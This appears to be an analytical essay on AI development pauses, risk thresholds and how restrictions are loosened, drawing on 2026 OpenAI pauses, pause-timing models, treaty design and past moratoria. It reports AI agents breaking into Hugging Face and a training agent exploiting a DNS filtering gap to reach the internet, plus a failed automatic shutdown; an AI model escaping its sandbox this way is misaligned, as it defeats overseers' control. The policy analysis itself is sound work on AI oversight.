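If there are 20 serious attempts a year and 5% of them get past the safeguards, one attempt a year has the model's help. The model can then be allowed to raise that attempt's chance of success by at most 0.01 percentage points. If better filters let only 0.5% through, the limit rises to 0.1 percentage points. Stronger safeguards can therefore make an ability acceptable that would otherwise be too dangerous.

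No laboratory trial of ordinary size could detect a rise of 0.01 percentage points. The company therefore has to choose an ability it can test for, such as guiding a beginner through a step where most attempts fail, and ask experts whether a model with that ability would exceed the limit. The threshold then depends on several guesses, but if the company publishes them, outsiders can dispute each one.

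In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought companies mostly asked whether a model's ability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely the harm was. A threshold set this way can be too strict, because attackers may lack access to the model or society may have good defences. Koessler and colleagues would use training compute only as a first filter, to identify which models are worth testing.

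OpenAI's rules in late 2026 still rely mainly on what a model can do. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity when, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A model that meets this definition, which comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and includes no probability of harm, needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has a separate document for complying with laws such as the EU AI Act, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says this document does depend on compute thresholds.

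OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. It describes a full safety case as still an aspiration. If regulators adopted this idea, a missing safety case would be enough to stop a run, even without warning signs.

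### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

An incident and a capability test together prompted OpenAI's first pause. Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company announced it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

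OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while researchers studied smaller ones, and much of the work on Astra was also still on hold. Safety research would be the first to move to the new, more secure systems. The company did not announce the withdrawal of any existing products from customers.

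By then OpenAI had isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and from its other systems. Its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered most dangerous, but now covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the monitored models.

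Anthropic thought its own safeguards made a pause like this unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused some training too.

### The second pause, in September

On 20 September, an agent OpenAI was training was working on a search task and was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in OpenAI's filtering of the Domain Name System, the internet's address book, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed both that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

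Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If the 30-minute rule from August applied to this alert, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had run its own attacks on the system to look for others. This halt was broader than the one in August, although the agent had only reached a chatbot. The wider scope makes sense if other runs relied on the same filter.

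OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, in environments with no internet connection (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*). It described its new safeguards on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

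Both times, OpenAI decided when to stop, how much to stop and when to resume. A company can react faster than a regulator because it knows what its models are doing. But it falls behind its rivals while it waits, which gives it a reason to set a low standard for resuming. Outsiders had no published test result they could use to check either decision to resume.

### Acting on an uncertain warning

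OpenAI paused work on Astra in early August without knowing whether the model was dangerous. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, so the warning was right. One correct warning is little evidence of how often such warnings are wrong, and a regulator needs to know this error rate before choosing how sensitive to make a trigger.

Suppose regulators test 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous. The test flags 18 of the dangerous models, but it also flags 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 18 of the 116 flagged models are dangerous, or about 16%. If a pause costs $100 million and prevents $2 billion of damage when the model really is dangerous, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. Regulators should therefore act on the warning even though it is probably false. The general rule, a simpler form of the option-value formula, is to act when:

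probability of danger, given the warning > cost of the restriction / damage it would prevent

The regulators can also change how strong a warning they require. The table gives the total losses from pauses and missed dangers for all 1,000 models.

| When to pause | Pauses | Dangerous models missed | Total cost if each miss does $2 billion of damage | Total cost if each miss does $40 billion of damage |
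|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 20 | $40 billion | $800 billion |
| On a strong warning | 20 | 10 | $22 billion | $402 billion |
| On a moderate warning | 116 | 2 | $15.6 billion | $91.6 billion |
| On a weak warning | 313 | 1 | $33.3 billion | $71.3 billion |
| Always | 1,000 | 0 | $100 billion | $100 billion |

Regulators should pause on a moderate warning in the case with the smaller damage, and on a weak one in the case with the larger damage, even though they would then face about 16 false alarms for every real danger they catch. OpenAI's 30-minute rule follows the same logic, since pausing one run for a few hours does little harm compared with a break-in.

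If the possible loss is human extinction, the rule justifies acting on almost any warning, and perhaps without one. A trigger is then of little use, and the dispute is again about how much risk of extinction is acceptable.

### Gan's model of when to pause

The timing of a pause also affects how much it achieves. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates this effect for a scenario that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses the best human experts at virtually every mental task. The AI Futures Project judges that, without restrictions, this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% risk that people permanently lose control of AI.

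The laboratory in the scenario doubles its computing power every six months. It uses half of that power to develop more capable models, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. Each month of safety research removes 8.3% of the danger from every later model. Nobody has measured that figure. Gan chose it to match another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that strict regulation would cut the risk to about 40%.

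Danger comes both from running the current model and from training a stronger one. A pause in development stops the second but not the first, so the value of pausing for one more month is:

*m* × *A* − *w*

Here *A* is the danger still to come, *m* is roughly the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the danger of running the current model for another month. Gan measures danger as a cumulative hazard *H*, which gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^(−*H*). A probability of 75% corresponds to a hazard of 1.386. At the start, the value of a month is:

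0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117

A one-month pause at that point lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. It helps because almost all the danger is still ahead, so new safety knowledge applies to nearly all of it, and because the current model is fairly harmless while researchers work.

The value of a month's pause then falls as the models become more dangerous, and it reaches zero at month 15.9. After that, running the current model for an extra month adds more danger than a month of research removes. The turning point comes at month 16.7 if the laboratory moves its development computing to safety research during the pause, and at month 14.8 if it stops research and uses all its computing for customers.

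This is a reason to start early, but not a good reason to rule out restrictions after month 16. The pause in Gan's model leaves the current AI model running. If the government also stopped people from using that AI model, which would be far more disruptive, *w* would be much smaller and a late pause could still be worthwhile.

The turning point depends on how quickly the danger grows, not on the 75% figure. If the danger at every stage were a tenth as large, *A* and *w* would shrink equally and the value would reach zero on the same date, though each month of pause would achieve less. In the scenario, progress is slow for a year and then very fast, with three quarters of the danger in roughly the last three months. AI is only halfway to the end of the scale at month 15.1, less than a month before an ordinary pause stops helping. A government that waited for obviously rapid progress would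 have almost no time to act. It would also struggle to tell which month of the scenario it was in, because companies and forecasters may disagree about when AI has fully automated software engineering.

Gan also examines the possibility that safety research becomes more productive as models improve, which is part of the reason Bostrom would pause late. If its productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge becomes useless, the best time to begin a year-long pause is month 9.2. Even under these assumptions, which favour waiting, beginning at once instead raises the risk only from 27% to 30%.

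The government might want to promise both a cap on monthly danger and a delay of no more than a year. In the scenario, without any safety research, the last model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Making it safe enough would take at least 17.2 months, even if the laboratory did nothing else. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the government can't keep both promises under any policy.

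If safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, one policy that can keep both is to spend a year on safety research alone and then resume development a year behind schedule. By then, computing power has grown so much that the laboratory needs only an eighth of it to follow its original path and can spend the rest on safety. At the 69% level, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. But customers receive no service for 30 months. Gan counts this as a loss of 13% of the value of five years of service, because service is normal again afterwards. A hospital or power company that could not go 30 months without the AI would be harmed more than this average. If all the frontier companies did this at once, the government would have to find other computing power for economically necessary uses.

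### What could end governments' ability to restrain AI

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks which developments would make it too late to restrain AI at all. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has in mind an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues drafted. The paper sorts 15 developments by how easily governments could reverse them.

| Reversing it would be | Developments |
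|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training algorithms; new methods that need far less computing, or that add ability by running a model for longer; a catastrophically dangerous model, whether a company keeps it, releases it or lets it run autonomously |
| Difficult | Widespread untracked chips; chip production in many more places; training spread over many small clusters; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI; a shift to more rival powers, or war between the United States and China |
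| Possible | Tampering with the devices that monitor chips; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to allow inspections; a lack of credible penalties |

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. A company that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival government that no copy survived. Barnett therefore thinks it is much easier to prevent the training of such a model than to control it afterwards.

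He recommends several steps that would not slow AI development now. Governments could find out where existing chips are, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small users to rent chips in large data centres instead of buying them. They could use export controls to keep chip manufacturing concentrated, and pay for research on devices that distinguish training a model from running one. They could also make developers report new capabilities and serious incidents, protect whistleblowers, and begin exchanging information with China.

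Barnett describes the costs as relatively small but does not estimate them. Most look modest beside those of a halt, though a university or small company that wants its own chips would lose something, and export controls can provoke retaliation. The more serious problem is that none of these steps stops algorithms from improving. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. The Scher agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. If the computing needed falls threefold each year, it would take about five and a half years before such a cluster could train, within a year, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today. If it falls sixtyfold, it would take about a year and a half. Tracking chips therefore preserves the option of restraint for a few years, and extending that time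 would require limits on research.

Barnett also admits there are no clear points of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so a government cannot use that number as a trigger. It could still choose a cautious threshold and, for example, tighten sales rules once a certain share of new chips goes to places it cannot inspect.

### The case for waiting for clearer evidence

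The strongest practical reason to wait is Amodei's point that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A country that used that year on a false alarm would have no lead left when a real danger appeared. Each false alarm would also make it harder to persuade companies and voters to accept the next restriction.

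Slowing down can increase the danger if safety research doesn't work. In Gan's scenario, when safety research produces nothing useful, limiting the share of computing power used to develop new models raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model. Making researchers use older models raises it by 16.8 points. An early year-long pause still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, but only because the laboratory gains computing power during the pause and then passes through the most dangerous stages faster. Gan acknowledges this benefit could disappear if faster progress is itself more dangerous.

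Better evidence can also arrive quickly. OpenAI at first could not rule out that Astra was dangerous, and 25 days later it concluded that the model met the threshold. It restricted the model during those 25 days, so the case supports a short, narrow restriction during testing more than it supports carrying on as before. The case also involved a danger that OpenAI could test for. But evidence about whether a future model would try to escape human control may take much longer to collect, and some of it may not exist until someone builds the model.

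Waiting is therefore easier to defend for a general halt to training than for a brief pause on one model, and hardest to defend for chip tracking and incident reports, which help produce the missing evidence. Gan would prioritize measuring how much safety research reduces danger and how well its results carry over to stronger models. The case for waiting is stronger if the results carry over poorly, but if they carry over well, a government that waits for more certainty loses some of the most valuable months.

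## How to loosen a restriction, and whether temporary ones end

A government that acts on uncertain warnings will restrict some AI that turns out to be safe. It will also restrict some AI that is dangerous now but becomes safe once researchers learn to control it. It needs a way to lift those restrictions without dropping the ones that still protect people. This is much easier if it settles five things at the start:

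1. the purpose of the restriction, stated precisely enough that people can tell when it has been served;
2. a relaxation condition, so that everyone knows what would loosen it;
3. a date by which someone must review it;
4. a body that decides whether the condition has been met;
5. a default, meaning what happens if that body cannot agree.

Recent American moratoria on new data centres, which respond largely to worries about electricity and the environment, show why the details of a temporary restriction matter. New York's began on 14 July 2026. It stops permits for facilities that draw 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year, while the state writes rules to protect the grid, the environment and people's bills (Jackson and Bernard, 2026, *How to Use Your Community’s Data Center Moratorium*). Officials therefore have a deadline and know what they are supposed to produce by then.

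Texas announced its own moratorium in September, shortly before an election. Governor Greg Abbott said he wanted to protect Texans' safety and quality of life, an aim too vague for anyone to tell when he had achieved it. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had predicted that he would lift the moratorium right after the vote. In November his office told the state's environmental regulator to start issuing permits again, according to Hawking (2026), in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*. It reportedly declared an investigation into 17 data centres complete, but nobody outside seems to know what the investigation found. Hawking is openly hostile to data centres, but the sequence of events is damaging even without his commentary. Hinojosa takes office in January and has promised a moratorium of her own, so developers may go through a halt, a rush and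 another halt within about six months.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, has the opposite problem. It would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres across the United States until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, shared the economic gains with workers, and prevented new data centres from raising electricity bills or worsening climate change. Even then, the halt would continue until a law expressly ended it. The bill has no end date, and a company could do nothing to satisfy the conditions except lobby Congress.

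The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and "strong public buy-in". Opinion polls could measure public support reasonably well. It is much less clear which scientists would count towards a consensus, or whether 80% of them would be enough.

### Sunset clauses and other defaults

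A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. This gives them a reason to revisit the rule but doesn't require them to examine the evidence. In 1994 the United States banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years, and the ban lapsed because Congress did not renew it. The Patriot Act of 2001 put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers. Congress made 14 permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two until 2020, when they lapsed because it failed to agree on new terms.

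The shorter a restriction's term, the more often lawmakers must renew it, and the more likely a useful one is to lapse. If lawmakers would renew a needed restriction four times out of five, one that expires every two years has a 41% chance of lasting ten years, because it needs four renewals. One that expires every five years needs a single renewal, so its chance is 80%. But if the restriction stops being useful after one year, the five-year term would keep it in place for another four years, while the two-year term would keep it for one.

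When several governments share a decision, the default can matter more than the condition for relaxing a limit. Suppose ten governments must all agree to change a limit, and each judges the evidence correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. Even when changing it is right, all ten will support the change only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The other 65% of the time, they fail to agree and the default applies.

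The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran made sanctions safer to lift by making them easier to restore. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions, but if a party to the deal reported a serious breach, they would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Iran's allies on the Council therefore could not veto their return. Britain, France and Germany invoked this rule in 2025 and the sanctions came back, though Russia and China disputed that this was lawful. An AI agreement could copy the rule, so that a loosened limit would tighten again after a serious incident unless governments voted to keep it loose.

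The best default depends on whether lifting a restriction too early or keeping it too long would be harder to undo. A ban on publishing a dangerous model's weights should therefore continue until someone lifts it. A 60-day waiting period can safely expire, because lawmakers can restore it. A ceiling on training could by default rise by a fixed factor instead of disappearing.

### Finke's criteria for a good condition

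Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, has looked more closely than most at how an AI treaty should end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that China and the NATO countries agree to a ceiling on training compute like the one in the Scher agreement. Some countries outside the agreement can still do some frontier development, and the members cannot switch off one another's chips. He judges relaxation conditions by four criteria:

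- Accuracy: the condition is met only when people have dealt with the danger, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a country can still change its mind and has a plausible way out.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

He then rates seven types of condition:

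| Type of condition | How the limit would loosen | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Members all consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | It expires unless members extend it | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | A member withdraws and gives its reasons | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Existing AI stops causing serious harm | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
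| Global AI project | Countries set up a joint, monitored project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | Safety research and society's defences reach a set standard | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Later specification | A new body proposes the conditions while the limit is in force | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they fear it less, they will probably care more about being free to leave and able to catch cheats.

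Only progress in preparedness gets a high rating for accuracy, and it is hard to define. A treaty could require mathematical proof that an AI system is safe, but many developers think this can't be done. It could require researchers to fully explain a model's outputs using concepts they can identify inside it, but they have not agreed on how to test such an explanation. Finke also suggests asking each government to submit plans for mass unemployment and other upheavals. Officials could easily check whether governments had submitted the plans, but not whether the plans would work.

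The high verifiability rating for the absence of incidents seems too generous. One database counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious people, but Finke himself points out that it can be unclear whether the AI, its user or its manufacturer caused the harm. More seriously, he doubts that a period without incidents under the ceiling would show that larger models were safe.

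A global project would remove the race between companies, since the members would develop the most advanced AI together and keep restricting everyone else. But the project would still need rules for when to go faster. If the treaty required a particular country to join, that country could keep the ceiling in place indefinitely by staying out.

### How earlier treaties let countries leave

Finke surveys arms-control and environmental treaties and finds that none lists conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly cover what happens if a country wants to leave early.

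| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice for leaving | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan, in 1934 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea, in 2003 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | United States, in 2002 |
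| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with up to 5 more | 3 months | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X says three.)

The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the arms treaties after it require a departing country to cite "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests, but the country itself decides which events qualify. The United States cited the threat of terrorist and rogue-state missiles when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Because that treaty had only two sides, the withdrawal ended it. North Korea has built nuclear weapons even though many governments still do not recognise its withdrawal from the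 Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A long notice period can outlast a government. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the exit rules kept it in until 4 November 2020, the day after he lost an election. His successor rejoined, so the country was out for only 107 days. An AI treaty with the same rules would be equally hard to leave quickly, but its members would also be bound by it for more than three years, however much AI changed in that time.

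A treaty without an exit clause wouldn't necessarily keep a country in. Under the general law of treaties, a country can't normally leave such a treaty unless the other members agree, but it can argue that circumstances have fundamentally changed. Finke thinks a likely case would be a country outside the agreement getting close to more advanced AI. A country can also stay in and cheat, as the Soviet Union did by running a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the convention that banned such weapons.

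### Five years, then perhaps two more

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for loosening the limit. These must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic upheaval in society. The member governments would then have to agree to them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

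The model for this is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer before they had agreed what to restrict. Two years later they added binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops faster, Finke would impose the limit at once and postpone only the conditions for loosening it. This is a sensible response to ignorance, because the members could learn how safety research fares under the limit before deciding what to require of it. However, the type of condition he recommends is the one he could not rate for accuracy, his most important criterion.

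The rule for deadlock is the weakest part. An extension needs agreement, so the limit apparently lapses if the members can't agree. A country that wants to resume training could reject every proposal and wait for the limit to lapse. Finke mentions letting a subset of members approve the move to the next phase, which would help if no single country could block it. But the United States and China would both expect to be in that subset.

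Finke derives the four months' notice from construction times. If a country outside the agreement got enough chips to train at the ceiling, the members would need time to stay ahead of it, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. But members that already have data centres could prepare during the notice period and start training the day it ended. If there were no capable outsider, he would drop the withdrawal clause.

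He gives no similar argument for five years, and over that time a fixed ceiling would in effect loosen as algorithms improve. Even if they improve only threefold a year, the slowest rate Barnett cites, it would loosen by a factor of 243. A model trained at the Scher agreement's ceiling would then be as capable as one trained with about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today, enough to count as a frontier model in New York. Unless an agreement also restricts research, as the Scher agreement does, its members may have to keep lowering the ceiling to stop AI from becoming more capable.

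### Conditions that companies can game

Companies that want to resume training will work hard to meet whatever condition the treaty sets, whether or not doing so makes AI safer. If the restriction instead ends on a fixed date, they can prepare for that date. Chips, data and methods that build up in the meantime, known as an overhang, could allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities when training resumes.

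A company can easily beat a safety test by taking it repeatedly. If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing by luck and the company can submit 20 slightly different versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Regulators could limit the number of attempts, count the failures, and keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model to answer them.

Finke gives an example of how much test results depend on who does the testing. Testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system. They succeeded on many of the ten test questions, but nobody found a method that worked on all ten. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limit too early.

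Three thousand hours is also short compared with the time people could spend attacking a widely used model. If a million people use a model for ten minutes a day and one in a thousand of them is trying to get past its safeguards, those thousand people will spend 3,000 hours on it in 18 days. A regulator could therefore require the system to withstand a long public test with large rewards before loosening any restrictions, though the test would cover only dangers that members of the public can look for.

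People who want to keep the limit can cheat as well. If the limit can be loosened only when there have been no AI incidents, someone could cause one on purpose. A rival state that is behind in AI might think this worth doing.

### Experts and the governments that ignore them

A treaty could leave the decision to a panel of scientists. Finke considers asking them to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. He expects governments to resist this, because they may weigh unemployment against rogue AI differently from the panel, or want to take more or less risk. They might accept a panel that judged narrower questions, such as whether researchers had solved a listed problem.

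The moratorium on commercial whaling shows that a restriction can stay in place even after experts have done what governments asked. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), a body of member governments, voted for it in 1982, and it took effect from 1986. IWC's *The 'moratorium'* says that members had struggled to set catch limits because the science was uncertain, and that they also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. The wording of the decision implied that catches above zero might be possible once scientists knew more.

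The commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a cautious method for setting catch limits, and the commission accepted it. But governments also wanted a system of inspectors and observers before they would lift the moratorium. This was reasonable, since Soviet fleets had secretly killed an enormous number of whales in earlier decades. Negotiators then spent years on DNA registers, costs, animal welfare and ship tracking, and by 2006 they had reached an impasse.

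In 2005 Japan proposed a scheme that would have lifted the moratorium. The proposal needed three quarters of the votes and got 23, with 29 against and 5 abstentions, so it would have failed even under a simple majority rule. Many members opposed commercial whaling regardless of how many whales there were, so no scientific finding could satisfy them. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling.

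The same could happen to an AI moratorium if some supporters want time for safety research while others never want superintelligence built. They could agree on the halt and discover only when the research succeeded that they disagree about whether to end it. The moratorium's purpose should therefore be explicit before anyone signs, even if some supporters drop out.

Sometimes nobody is able to meet the condition for lifting a restriction. In 1976 California barred new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a way to permanently dispose of their most dangerous waste. Nearly fifty years later, it still had not approved one. The state had set a condition that depended on federal politicians, who could not agree on where to put the waste. The whaling moratorium at least made the body that imposed it responsible for meeting its conditions.

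### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to the 1980s

Biologists were much quicker to resume work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, after a moratorium of about seven months. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. The following February, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to its estimated danger, and that a few experiments should wait.

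The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this into detailed rules in 1976. Laboratories had to meet one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms. For riskier experiments they also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The rules prohibited a few kinds of experiment.

NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments. Researchers had gained experience without seeing the harms they feared. NIH scientists had also tested one of the worst fears by exposing mice to bacteria that carried the DNA of a tumour virus, and found little danger. The remaining rules stayed in place, but NIH (2026) proposed in August to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards and reduces the administrative burden on low-risk research.

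This is the best precedent for a graduated restriction on AI. The containment levels let safe work continue, which produced evidence for loosening the rules on the rest. But the biologists who asked for the halt wanted to do the experiments themselves, few companies had money at stake, and the dangers turned out to be smaller than they had feared. They also had laboratories that could contain a dangerous experiment, which OpenAI's test environments twice failed to do in 2026. And the safety of one bacterium is better evidence about a similar bacterium than the safety of one model is about a much more capable model.

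### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2026

Gain-of-function experiments can make a virus more contagious or deadly, so that scientists can learn which changes to watch for in nature. In 2012 two groups made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers responded by stopping H5N1 work for a year, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

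A wider halt began in October 2014, when the US government responded to a series of safety failures at government laboratories. It stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses while it assessed the risks and benefits. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that the process should end in 2015, but it lasted until December 2017. According to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*, the government had paused 21 projects.

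NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) explained that, in place of the pause, a multidisciplinary panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) would review work that could produce an especially dangerous pathogen before the government funded it. HHS later listed only three projects that had gone through this review, two of which had passed scientific review in 2013. That number alone doesn't show whether the licensing system works or catches hardly anything. Perhaps few scientists wanted to do such dangerous work, but the definition of that work may also have been too narrow, or the prospect of a review may have put people off.

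The restriction then returned in a harsher form. An executive order in May 2025 suspended federally funded "dangerous" gain-of-function research until officials had written a new policy, which was due in 120 days but took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that some research should not take place "in any circumstance". The policy covers only federally supported work for now, though officials will consider measures for private research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy defines several categories too broadly and will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

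The 2014 pause ended as its designers intended because they had tied it to a process that officials could finish. But the government never settled what level of danger was acceptable, and nine years later another administration answered that question differently. An AI restriction could likewise be reimposed, even if it had a good condition for relaxing it. A pause in government funding would also have little effect on frontier AI, because private investors pay for its development.

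### Genetically modified crops in the EU, 1998 to 2004

The EU stopped approving new genetically modified crops after October 1998 without passing a law against them. In June 1999 five member governments, including France and Italy, announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling the crops and tracing them through the food chain. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which later ruled that the delay was unjustified.

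The labelling and tracing rules took effect in April 2004. A month later the European Commission approved a type of sweetcorn for import. The member governments had deadlocked, and EU procedure allowed the Commission to decide in that case. So a clear condition and a rule for deadlock ended the moratorium after more than five and a half years, though pressure from trading partners probably helped.

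Much less changed for European farmers. The EU later approved dozens of modified crops for import, but only one new one for planting, a potato in 2010. Its developer gave up selling it in Europe within two years. In 2015 the EU let individual countries ban the planting of approved crops, and more than half of them did. Regulators had satisfied the stated condition, but many voters still did not want the crops and saw little benefit in them. Companies moved their research elsewhere. AI has a better chance of recovering from a restriction on its use, since many voters already use it and would notice what they had lost. A halt to training is closer to the European case, because voters would never have used the models it prevented and so would not miss them.

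### Lasting too long and ending too soon

The recombinant DNA moratorium ended quickly because the people who wanted to resume the work helped write the rules for resuming it. American officials could end the gain-of-function pause by themselves. The EU needed new laws and a way around a deadlock, and the whaling commission needed the agreement of three quarters of its members, many of whom did not want whaling to resume. These are only a few cases, and each had several causes, but they suggest that how easily a restriction ends depends a great deal on who has to agree and whether they want the activity back.

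Opponents of a halt to AI therefore reasonably fear that it would never end. People would blame officials for approving a model that caused a disaster, but few would blame them for a cure that nobody discovered because the halt continued. A restriction can also become lasting without a ban. In the United States, no reactor approved for construction after 1978 came into service until 2023. Regulation was only partly responsible, since costs were high and demand for electricity was weak. By the time companies tried again, many of the people who knew how to build reactors had retired.

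Supporters of a halt fear that it would end too soon, and they can cite Texas, where one of the first projects permitted after the moratorium was SpaceX's $24 billion data centre. AI companies have far more money and influence than the whalers or the molecular biologists of 1974 had. Governments also want AI for their armed forces, and any of them could cite fear of a rival as an extraordinary event.

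The second fear seems better founded in the first few years of a restriction on training, while the companies are rich, their research teams are intact and other countries may be catching up. If the restriction survives that long, the first fear could become the better founded one, because investors will have put their money elsewhere, researchers will have found other work, and fewer people will be left to argue for resuming, even if safety research has succeeded.

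A treaty could allow for this by changing the voting rule over time. For the first three years, members might need a three-quarters majority to loosen the limit, unless an independent test had shown that the agreed condition was met. After that, a simple majority could loosen it, and after ten years the limit would lapse unless a majority voted to keep it. A powerful country could still withdraw, but it would have less reason to leave early if it knew the limit would become easier to lift.

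## How restrictions fail or do harm

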